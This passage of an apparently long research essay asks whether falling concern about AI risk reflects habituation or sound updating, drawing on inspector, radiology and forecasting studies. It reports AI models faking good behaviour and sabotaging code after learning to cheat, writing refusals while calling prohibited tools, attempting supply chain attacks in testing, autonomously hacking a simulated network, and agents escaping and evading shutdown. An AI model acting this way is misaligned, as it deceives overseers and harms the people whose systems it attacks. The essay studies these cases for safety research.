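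People asked to re-rate an incident may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to look consistent, so researchers should leave out famous incidents and mix the old ones with new ones. Researchers also can't get new ratings from people who have left, but a company that kept everyone's first ratings could check whether those who left were more alarmed from the start.

If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 16 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap between veterans and newcomers. Detecting the briefing's effect of 0.5 points would take about 140 people in each half of the newcomers, so several companies would probably have to pool their new staff.

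The closest thing to a trial of such a briefing is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event on whether AI threatens human survival. Their average estimate of the risk rose by six percentage points. Among the 15 with little prior familiarity with the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate, compared with 22 per cent of the 32 who were highly familiar with it. The study did not randomly assign people to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted.

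The well-informed had presumably heard most of the arguments already, so their smaller response is what we should expect from calibrated updating, even though it looks like habituation. They had not started out calmer, since people's estimates before the event were not significantly correlated with their familiarity with the subject.

### Newcomers with a lower standard

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Each generation therefore measured decline from a lower starting point, and the newcomers were the ones who found a depleted sea acceptable, which is the opposite of what a fresh-eyes comparison is meant to find.

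Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages or levels of experience perceive environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered better conditions or noticed more decline. The count doesn't measure how large the differences were. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, and researchers who found no difference may not have published.

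All the studies compared people of different ages at one moment, so they can't show whether anyone's standard had slipped over time or whether the generations had always differed. Researchers call it *personal amnesia* when people's standards slip because they forget a change they lived through, and *generational amnesia* when younger people never learn what conditions used to be. Personal amnesia is much closer to habituation.

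*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* tried to distinguish generational from personal amnesia by asking the British public about ten bird species and comparing the answers with long-term records. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020), it found generational amnesia, but only a few participants showed personal amnesia, knowing roughly how common the birds were now but not remembering any change. Older participants judged the declines of the house sparrow and the tree pipit more accurately and were more likely to support conserving them.

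The effect may be weaker among people who work with the evidence. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or manage birds in England. Experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were, had once been or should be, and the estimated effects were so small that they would matter little even if a larger sample confirmed them. This may be because these people can consult bird counts instead of relying on memory. Staff who regularly reread old incident reports might be protected in the same way.

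If veterans at an AI company have got used to agents breaking rules, and newcomers arrive thinking that this is what agents do, both groups may give an incident the same rating. Comparing the two groups would then fail to show that the standard had fallen. The veterans' ratings from years earlier would show it, because they were made before the standard changed.

### Fresh eyes where the outcome is known

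When veterans and newcomers rate the same incidents differently, the gap alone doesn't show which group is right. Studies of inspectors and doctors provide better evidence, because researchers can compare those professionals' judgments with what happened later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to factories that make medical devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared the investigators' verdicts over seven years with later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). Verdicts predicted recalls well on an investigator's first visit to a plant but became unreliable as the investigator got to know it. Compared with a first visit, the risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after the same investigator's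 second visit and 57 per cent higher after the third.

In an online appendix, Ball and colleagues show that experience at other plants made no clear difference, so the problem was familiarity with one plant, not years in the job. Returning investigators also didn't give significantly fewer of the most severe verdicts, so anyone who compared only their verdicts with those of new investigators would have found nothing wrong. But if the risk of a recall had risen and the verdicts hadn't become harsher, the investigators were in effect too lenient.

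This may not have been habituation. Siemsen suggests that plant managers relax their standards once they know the investigator, in which case the plant accounts for part of the change. Neither the outcome of a plant's last inspection nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator had been there, which is evidence against another explanation, that the FDA was sending the same people back to its most troublesome plants.

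The increase in risk came from consecutive visits by the same investigator. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, each earlier visit by the returning investigator was associated with a recall risk about 40 per cent lower. Knowing a plant may therefore be useful as long as another person sometimes inspects it. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel.

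Intensive care offers a similar case. In *Nighttime Cross-Coverage Is Associated with Decreased Intensive Care Unit Mortality*, Amaral, Barros and colleagues (2014) followed 629 admissions to see how patients fared when a doctor covering for a colleague looked after them at night. Each day of such cover was associated with 23 per cent lower odds of dying in the unit (confidence interval 1 to 40 per cent lower), despite the expected danger of losing information in the handover. The covering doctors also made night-time decisions about twice as often, and gave more painkillers and more blood. This might have looked like newcomers overreacting if the study had not also recorded deaths. Given the lower death rate, Amaral and colleagues suggest that a "second look" may correct mistakes, but their study was observational and covered only one centre.

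In both cases the fresh observer was new to the plant or the patient but had the same kind of training as the regular one. An AI company could copy this by asking experienced staff from another team to review an incident. That would remove much of the difference in knowledge, but staff from both teams might still be used to the same things.

A study of mammogram reading shows what can happen when people are new to the work itself. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 28 radiologists the same 200 mammograms. Thirty were from women who had cancer, and 170 were from women who were still free of it two years later. The radiologists did not know which women had cancer or how many did. Twenty-one read mammograms routinely, and seven did so rarely or were still in training.

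The seven found 84 per cent of the cancers, and the routine readers found 85 per cent. But the seven also raised false alarms for 44 per cent of the healthy women, compared with 34 per cent for the routine readers. Their extra alarms were an overreaction, since they led to more unnecessary tests without finding more cancers.

The age differences among the routine readers look more like a dulled response. Readers over 45 found 81 per cent of the cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 32 per cent, compared with 90 and 42 per cent for those under 45. When Molins and colleagues allowed for other kinds of experience, the difference in cancers found fell just short of statistical significance.

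A much larger study by Barlow, Chi and colleagues, *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists*, found the same trade-off. It linked 469,512 mammograms read by 124 radiologists to later cancer diagnoses. Radiologists with more years of experience missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They needed to see something more suspicious before calling a woman back, but were no better or worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

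That fits habituation, but another result from the study doesn't. Radiologists who read more mammograms each year found more cancers and raised more false alarms. If repetition alone dulled the response, they should have been among the least alarmed. Something else that comes with years in the job, such as learning how past cases ended, may be responsible. In the Spanish study, radiologists who routinely followed up the women they had called back raised fewer false alarms.

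The evidence is less clear when there is no later diagnosis to check judgments against. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* cites studies showing that clinicians underestimate patients' pain, especially after long experience. A popular theory is that seeing severe suffering every day changes their idea of extreme pain. One study discussed in *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements about Low Back Pain* found that people with a lot of exposure to pain were as sensitive to expressions of it as others were, but less likely to judge that someone was in pain.

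However, *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, an emergency department study, found that no characteristic of the physicians independently predicted underestimation of patients' pain. It argues that the physicians were probably more objective than the patients, because every patient whose pain they had underestimated later improved. This argument is weak, since a patient can be in severe pain and still improve with treatment.

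### Who has rated AI behaviour

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how new and long-serving staff rate the same AI incidents. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) comes closest. It compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated the same 71 statements about what AI might do in the future. The average risk rating was 19.3 per cent among the experts and 34.7 per cent among the public (these are positions on a rating scale, not probabilities).

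The experts also thought the predictions were more likely to come true and more useful than lay people did. They may have been less worried because they knew more or had got used to AI, but people who dislike AI are also less likely to make a career of it. In another comparison, the public gave a large AI harm event lower odds than experts did, so lay people are not always the more alarmed group.

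Researchers may already have some of the data for a comparison based on actual AI behaviour. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) had students and experts rate how harmful the output of small language models was, to test whether larger models could do the judging. Comparing the students' ratings with the experts' would be a useful first step, although it wouldn't separate the effects of exposure from those of knowledge.

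Experts disagree with each other, so they don't provide a single standard to compare newcomers with. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), experts rating the same AI responses disagreed most on the items where a mistake could be most dangerous. The average deviation was 0.60 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A company with only three veterans might therefore find or miss a gap between veterans and newcomers depending on which three it had.

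The clearest sign of desensitization comes from ratings of comments written by people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that having witnessed toxic content online multiplied the odds of calling a new comment toxic by 0.78, while having been the target of it multiplied them by 1.48. If someone with neither experience would call a given comment toxic half the time, an otherwise similar witness would do so 44 per cent of the time and a target 60 per cent.

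The participants described their experiences after rating the comments, so the rating task may have influenced what they reported. But people who are quick to call things toxic should also remember witnessing more toxic content, which would push the result for witnesses in the opposite direction. If the same pattern holds for AI, reading incident reports all day might make someone less easily alarmed, while having an agent delete their own files might make them more easily alarmed. A study should therefore record both the kind and the amount of experience its veterans have had.

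### Whose ratings predict later harm

Newcomers may be more alarmed because they still see a danger that veterans have stopped noticing, or because they can't yet tell a serious fault from a harmless one. To find out which, a company would need to collect ratings soon after each incident and then check whether the same fault went on to cause greater harm. Suppose it does this for 100 incidents, 20 of which lead to something worse within two years:

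| Invented results | Incidents rated serious | Of the 20 that led to worse harm | Of the 80 that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Newcomers | 60 | 18 | 42 |

The newcomers missed two dangerous incidents and the veterans missed six, but the newcomers raised 31 more false alarms. Following the newcomers' ratings would therefore mean 35 extra investigations to find four more dangerous incidents, or about nine investigations for each. The extra investigations are worthwhile if the incidents could lead to deaths, but not if they would only annoy customers.

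These totals still don't show which group is better at recognizing danger, because the newcomers call so many more incidents serious. For a fair comparison, the company could check how many of the newcomers' 25 highest-rated incidents led to worse harm. If 14 did, the two groups are equally good at picking out dangerous incidents and differ only in how readily they call incidents serious, like the radiologists in Barlow and colleagues' study. If only eight did, experience has taught the veterans to recognize danger better. If 18 did, the newcomers are the better judges, and it is hard to argue that the veterans are calmer because they know more.

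The company will presumably fix the faults that look most serious, which makes the test harder to interpret. If an incident that newcomers rated 6 led to no further harm, the fault may have been harmless or the repair may have worked. The company should therefore record what it did about each incident and compare ratings among incidents that received similar repairs. It could also use old incidents whose outcomes it knows, as the mammogram study did, provided that neither group has heard how they ended.

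Even a good record of this kind would only show who is better at judging ordinary failures, because there has been no AI catastrophe to check anyone's ratings against. Veterans who can reliably tell which agent will delete more files may be no better than newcomers at telling which one could escape human control.

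## Whether concern follows conversational manner or dangerous capability

Most people form their impression of an AI model by talking to it, and conversation reveals very little about whether a model could break into a company's network. Concern could have fallen simply because chatbots used to sound unstable and now sound composed. People would then be responding to new evidence, which isn't habituation, but the evidence would have little bearing on the danger, so it wouldn't be calibrated updating either.

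*Conversational polish* is how fluent, polite and composed a model seems in conversation. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as autonomous hacking. The hypothesis is that people's concern follows polish, although the danger depends much more on capability.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him, and described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Roose (2023) reported in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he was "deeply unsettled, even frightened", a week after naming Bing his new favourite search engine.

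An earlier version had been just as hostile months before. According to Fortune (2023), it told a user in India named Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, it called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in response to Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

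Mollman (2023) describes Microsoft and OpenAI hurrying to reassure the public. Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns because the strangest replies came in long ones. The chatbot seemed calmer almost overnight, but the underlying model's abilities had not changed. Anyone whose fear of AI faded that weekend had learned only about how Microsoft ran its product, not about what the model could do.

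The transcript had been weak evidence to begin with. Roose acknowledged having pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, and *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the exchange to improvised theatre, in which performers go along with whatever their partner starts. A model can also write about hacking a computer without being able to do it. The conversation was better evidence for Roose's other worry, that such models would learn to talk people into harmful acts, because persuasion is one dangerous capability that shows in conversation.

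### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated company

By the autumn of 2026, polite models could do what Sydney had only written about. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how three OpenAI models did against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route, so the models had to find their own way in without human help.

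| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are enough to show that the success was no fluke, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all of them. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

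The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It also notes that a setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, though it did not give them login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

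AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable if it refers to the models' abilities, since the test may not have shown everything they can do. But they might succeed less often against a real company, whose security team might notice them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't establish a limit on its abilities, since it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

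A second evaluator, Irregular, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against the fully hardened targets.

Someone who only chatted with the two models would have been unlikely to notice any of this. If anything, OpenAI presented the more dangerous model as the better behaved. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding finds it unintentionally comical that the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking was also the one OpenAI would trust as a guest at a formal dinner party.

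### What a pleasant manner does to trust

Testing whether manner alone changes people's judgment requires keeping the content the same. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Both chatbots answered half the questions correctly and half incorrectly. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot named either a tigress from Champawat (right) or the malaria mosquito (wrong).

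People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. They could look up the answers, but some checked everything and others checked nothing, depending mainly on what they already thought of chatbots.

Earlier findings were mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which a chatbot's warmth lowered the risk people perceived in it but didn't make them more willing to accept it, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites evidence that people forgive a chatbot's mistakes more easily when it seems human. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research that found warmth influences trust in AI more strongly than competence does.

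Training a model to be warmer can make it less reliable, so a warm manner is not good evidence of reliability. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models on real conversations with the replies rewritten in a warmer style, then asked them questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

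When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to be cold and direct, error rates changed by between 3 points up and 13 points down, so retraining in general did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. In a 2025 version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, also raised error rates, but by less and not as consistently.

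These results show that a developer can greatly change a model's manner while its general abilities stay nearly the same. They don't mean that every warm model is unreliable, since a company could train for warmth and accuracy together. Developers also have a commercial reason to change a model's manner. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which people preferred flattering models to blunter ones, even when the flattering ones gave bad advice.

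All this research is about trust in a chatbot's answers, and a person can trust a chatbot's medical advice while still thinking that AI may cause a catastrophe. The experiments make the hypothesis plausible, but none measured how dangerous participants thought the model was to other people.

### Could good manners be evidence of good training?

There is a serious case for being reassured by a polite chatbot. Microsoft didn't want Sydney to threaten people, so the threats showed that its developers had failed to control it. A model that stays polite for years while millions of people try to provoke it suggests that its developer has become better at making models behave as intended. The same skill should help keep an AI agent from misusing its abilities. On this view, people who relaxed as chatbots improved were updating sensibly on evidence about control.

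How much a model's composure should reassure people depends on how often unsafe models are composed too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of models that are safe as agents are composed in conversation, as are 90 per cent of those that aren't. If somebody starts out 50 per cent confident that a model is safe, their confidence should rise only to 51 per cent if they find it composed, but fall to 33 per cent if they find it erratic. Sydney's outbursts could therefore have been a good reason to worry, even though the composure of today's models is hardly a reason to stop. Composure may have been stronger evidence of safety in 2023, when some developers couldn't yet achieve it.

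The objection also depends on good conduct carrying over from conversation to action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested this by giving models the same harmful requests as chat messages and as agent tasks with tools. The models refused between 44 and 76 per cent of the chat messages, but often carried out the same requests when they could use a tool. The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in the tool version, and restoring it to its chat level stopped only a minority of the unsafe actions in most models, so chat training partly carries over.

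A model's conversational manner can differ from what it does, even within a single reply. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a model wrote a refusal while calling the prohibited tool, so anyone who read only the text would have thought it was behaving well.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported what may be the clearest case against the objection. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as faking good behaviour and trying to sabotage code. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, so safety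 training had produced its good manners without correcting the conduct that mattered most.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training worked better, which supports a weaker version of the objection. Good manners can be evidence of safe conduct if the developer trained the model in settings like the one where it will act, but an outsider can't tell from a conversation whether it did.

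*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of training can make an agent's actions safe. A model can learn to recognize harmful text because the harm is in the text itself, but the harm in an action often depends on whether the user authorized it, which may not appear anywhere in what the model reads. For example, a command to delete a folder is helpful if the folder's owner asked for it and destructive otherwise. The paper concludes that safety must come from restricting what the agent can do.

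That conclusion seems too strong, because varied training did help in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. But existing agents have trouble with the distinction. *AgentBoundary* (2026) compared agents on 2,787 families of closely matched tasks and found none that consistently both did the authorized work and blocked hidden harm.

A developer's best reply is to measure conduct in agentic tasks directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and keeps more reliably to what users have authorized. Gooding recounts that in a simulation of about 54,000 agentic tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, so the more polished model also seems to have acted better in this case. People who know these figures have a reason, apart from the model's manners, to worry less about how often such a model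 misbehaves.

They also have to consider how much harm each lapse could do. If Astra's lapses are half as frequent as Sol's but more than twice as harmful, the expected harm from them has risen. This is plausible, because Astra can break into a network that Sol never managed to enter. A low rate of misconduct also doesn't protect against someone who obtains the model with its safeguards off.

### A two-by-two experiment

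To separate the effects of manner and capability, researchers would need four versions of a chatbot. They could take one model that fails to break into a test network and one that succeeds every time, and train a composed and an erratic version of each, much as Ibrahim and colleagues trained theirs to be warm or cold. They would have to check that this training hadn't changed the hacking results. Each participant would talk to one version, without being able to use its hacking tools, and read its true test results.

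All four versions would also need to break rules equally often in agentic tasks, and participants should know this. Otherwise participants could reasonably worry more about an erratic model, because its conversational manner might indicate how it behaves in those tasks.

As in the experiment with incident reports, participants would estimate the probability of serious harm, rate their worry and make a decision, in this case whether to give the model access to their email. To test the effect of habituation as well, the researchers could randomly assign half the participants to use another chatbot with a composed manner every day for a month beforehand.

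| Version | If concern follows capability | If concern follows polish | If people habituate to composed chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, can't break in | Low | High | About the same with or without the month of use |
| Erratic, can break in | High | High | About the same with or without the month of use |
| Composed, can't break in | Low | Low | Lower after the month of use |
| Composed, can break in | High | Low | Lower after the month of use |

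Calibrated participants' estimates should follow the capability column. If motivated reasoning explains the decline, people who rely on AI for their income would give lower estimates than others for all four versions.

Suppose that participants without the month of use put the probability of serious harm at 26 per cent for the erratic version that can't break in and 30 per cent for the erratic one that can. For the composed versions, they say 10 and 14 per cent. Then:

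effect of capability = ((30 − 26) + (14 − 10)) / 2 = 4 points

effect of an erratic manner = ((26 − 10) + (30 − 14)) / 2 = 16 points

This would strongly support the hypothesis, but it wouldn't mean that manner generally matters four times as much as capability, because a milder version of "erratic" or a more frightening test result would change the ratio. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 1,200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point effect.

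The experiment would also have to measure capability and worry separately from understanding. A participant who has never heard of a simulated network may ignore the test result because they don't understand it, whereas everyone understands a threat. Adding a short explanation of what a successful attack could do, for example to a hospital, would show whether the participant was indifferent or just unfamiliar with the language.

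### Which way concern has moved

Since 2023, the best-known chatbots have gone from erratic to composed and have become able to hack a network. With the invented figures, these changes would lower the average estimate from 26 to 14 per cent. If people's concern followed capability alone, it should have risen instead.

Concern among the American public rose somewhat in 2026, while the models became more polished than ever, so polish can't have been the main influence on overall concern. If it reassured people, something else outweighed it, possibly news reports. Most people have never watched an AI agent break out of a test, but they can read about it, and their own chatbot's pleasant manner may not reassure them about somebody else's agent. Polls about AI in general also pick up worries about jobs, which a competent chatbot may increase however polite it is.

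The drop in concern about extinction between April 2023 and late 2024 better fits the hypothesis that concern follows conversational manner, since it began soon after Sydney disappeared from the news. But fading attention to that spring's open letter could explain the drop equally well.

Some institutions do respond to capability. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But the centre employs experts to read test results and had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so its reaction is a poor guide to anyone else's.

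A pollster could learn more about ordinary people with a simpler experiment than the two-by-two. One randomly assigned group would read a page of Sydney's threats, another a page about the Zero Energy result, and a third neither. If the Sydney page raised people's estimates of the danger from today's AI more than the Zero Energy page did, the difference would be hard to defend as calibrated updating, because Microsoft curbed Sydney's behavior in 2023, while the break-ins in the Zero Energy result came from models that OpenAI released in 2026.

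## Whether beliefs move on the variables that predict catastrophe

Reading about the Zero Energy break-ins should change someone's estimate of the danger only if they think hacking ability affects it. Someone else might expect an AI catastrophe, if one comes, to start with a war or an engineered disease. Testing people against their own account of the danger is therefore fairer than testing them against somebody else's. For such a test, people list the variables they say drive the risk and estimate the risk for each way those variables could turn out. Anyone can later check whether their overall estimate has moved as the variables did.

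If U is an AI catastrophe and C is an event on the list, then:

change in P(U) = change in P(C) × (P(U | C) − P(U | not C))

Suppose somebody puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent if AI agents learn to copy themselves and evade shutdown, and at 10 per cent if they don't. If new evidence raises the probability that agents will learn this from 20 to 50 per cent, the person's overall estimate should rise from 14 to 20 per cent. If it falls instead because chatbots have become more pleasant to talk to, it has changed in response to something it wasn't based on. The person may also revise the 30 or the 10, but that changes their account of the danger, and they should be able to say why.

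The Challenger commission could check NASA's reasoning about cold weather against actual O-ring damage. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. A variable can only be "predictive" according to somebody's stated model or a panel's forecasts of what would follow from what. The test can identify people who ignore their own model, but it has a serious weakness, which is that anyone who faithfully follows a bad model will pass. NASA's managers would have passed it the night before the launch if they had written down that temperature didn't matter.

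A single probability can also hide what changed. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and compares the risk to rolling a die that has a star on one side and perhaps on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who learns that two of the uncertain sides are blank should lower the upper bound to 2/6 and keep the lower bound at 1/6. They have good reason to be less concerned, although the danger they were sure of hasn't changed.

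### What an expert panel's forecasts imply

Using a panel at least avoids relying on one person's model. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. The scenarios include a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

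| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose somebody accepts the figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, treats these two scenarios as the only possibilities. They then raise their probability of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent:

before: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

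after: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

Someone who accepts the panel's figures and the faster progress, yet reports falling concern, needs to explain why. They might now think rapid progress is less dangerous than the panel does, but to bring their estimate below 3.6 per cent, they would have to cut the risk under rapid progress from 10 per cent to less than 4.7 per cent. They should be able to name something they have learned that justifies more than halving it.

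The sum is only an illustration, because the medians for slow and rapid progress may come from different experts, and perhaps nobody on the panel holds both views. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers, because optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. A rise in the probability of rapid progress was also plausible, since the panel's experts had underestimated progress on a hard programming test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

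The panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who said beforehand that a smaller disaster would make governments act can lower their estimate of catastrophic risk once governments do act, but not merely because the disaster has happened.

The survey also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if it happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035.

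We can use these figures to work out how fast concern should fall if no such event occurs. An expert who starts at 62 per cent should be at about 55 per cent in 2031 and 45 per cent in 2035. An expert who has dropped to 20 per cent by 2031, with no other news, has lowered their estimate much too fast.

### Questions that would change people's minds

The institute has also tried to find out which other variables matter to people who disagree about the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to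 0.12 per cent.

The participants proposed questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their estimates. For each question, they gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of the catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers worked out the estimate for a "no" and ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much the answer would move a person's estimate on average:

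value of information = P(C) × D(if yes) + P(not C) × D(if no)

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the person's present estimate and q is the estimate after the answer. An event that would change the estimate a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. To make the scores easier to interpret, Rosenberg and colleagues divided them by the score for learning outright whether the catastrophe would occur.

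In one example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it did, her estimate of the catastrophe would rise to 28 per cent, and if it didn't, her estimate would fall to 15.7 per cent. The answer would remove only about 2 per cent of her uncertainty, yet this would have been among the most informative questions the worried group had.

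Some of the highest-ranked questions were:

| Event by 2030 | Probability | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried group** | | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% |
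| **Sceptics** | | | |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |

(All the figures are group medians, so the rows don't balance exactly.)

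Because the lists differ so much, the same news can properly calm one person and leave another unmoved. A theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI models pursue what people intend, would remove most of the worried group's concern but wouldn't change the sceptics' estimates, since they gave little weight to theory in either direction.

The sceptics said their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, if METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. In 2023 they put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at 1 per cent. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't meet all those conditions, but it should have made the finding look more likely. A sceptic who now gives it a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) should have raised their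 estimate from about 0.11 to 0.37 per cent. A sceptic whose estimate is still 0.1 per cent has either changed their mind about what the finding would mean or isn't updating as they said they would.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030. So anyone who says they are less worried because AI hasn't transformed the economy is citing evidence that neither group expected to learn much from. But participants spent at most ten minutes on this question, and several pointed out that 4 per cent growth isn't very unusual. A question about far faster growth by 2070 had more value for the worried group than any question due by 2030.

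For both groups, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible but also allows habituation to spread. If the five alignment researchers merely got used to the danger and halved their estimates, the worried participants would lower theirs from 25 to 6 per cent and still pass the test. Other people's opinions should therefore count as a variable only if those people say what changed their minds.

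McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better forecasting questions in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to each describe a series of increasingly strong warning signs leading to human extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. After a quick first round to narrow these down, eight superforecasters and 11 experts made more careful forecasts.

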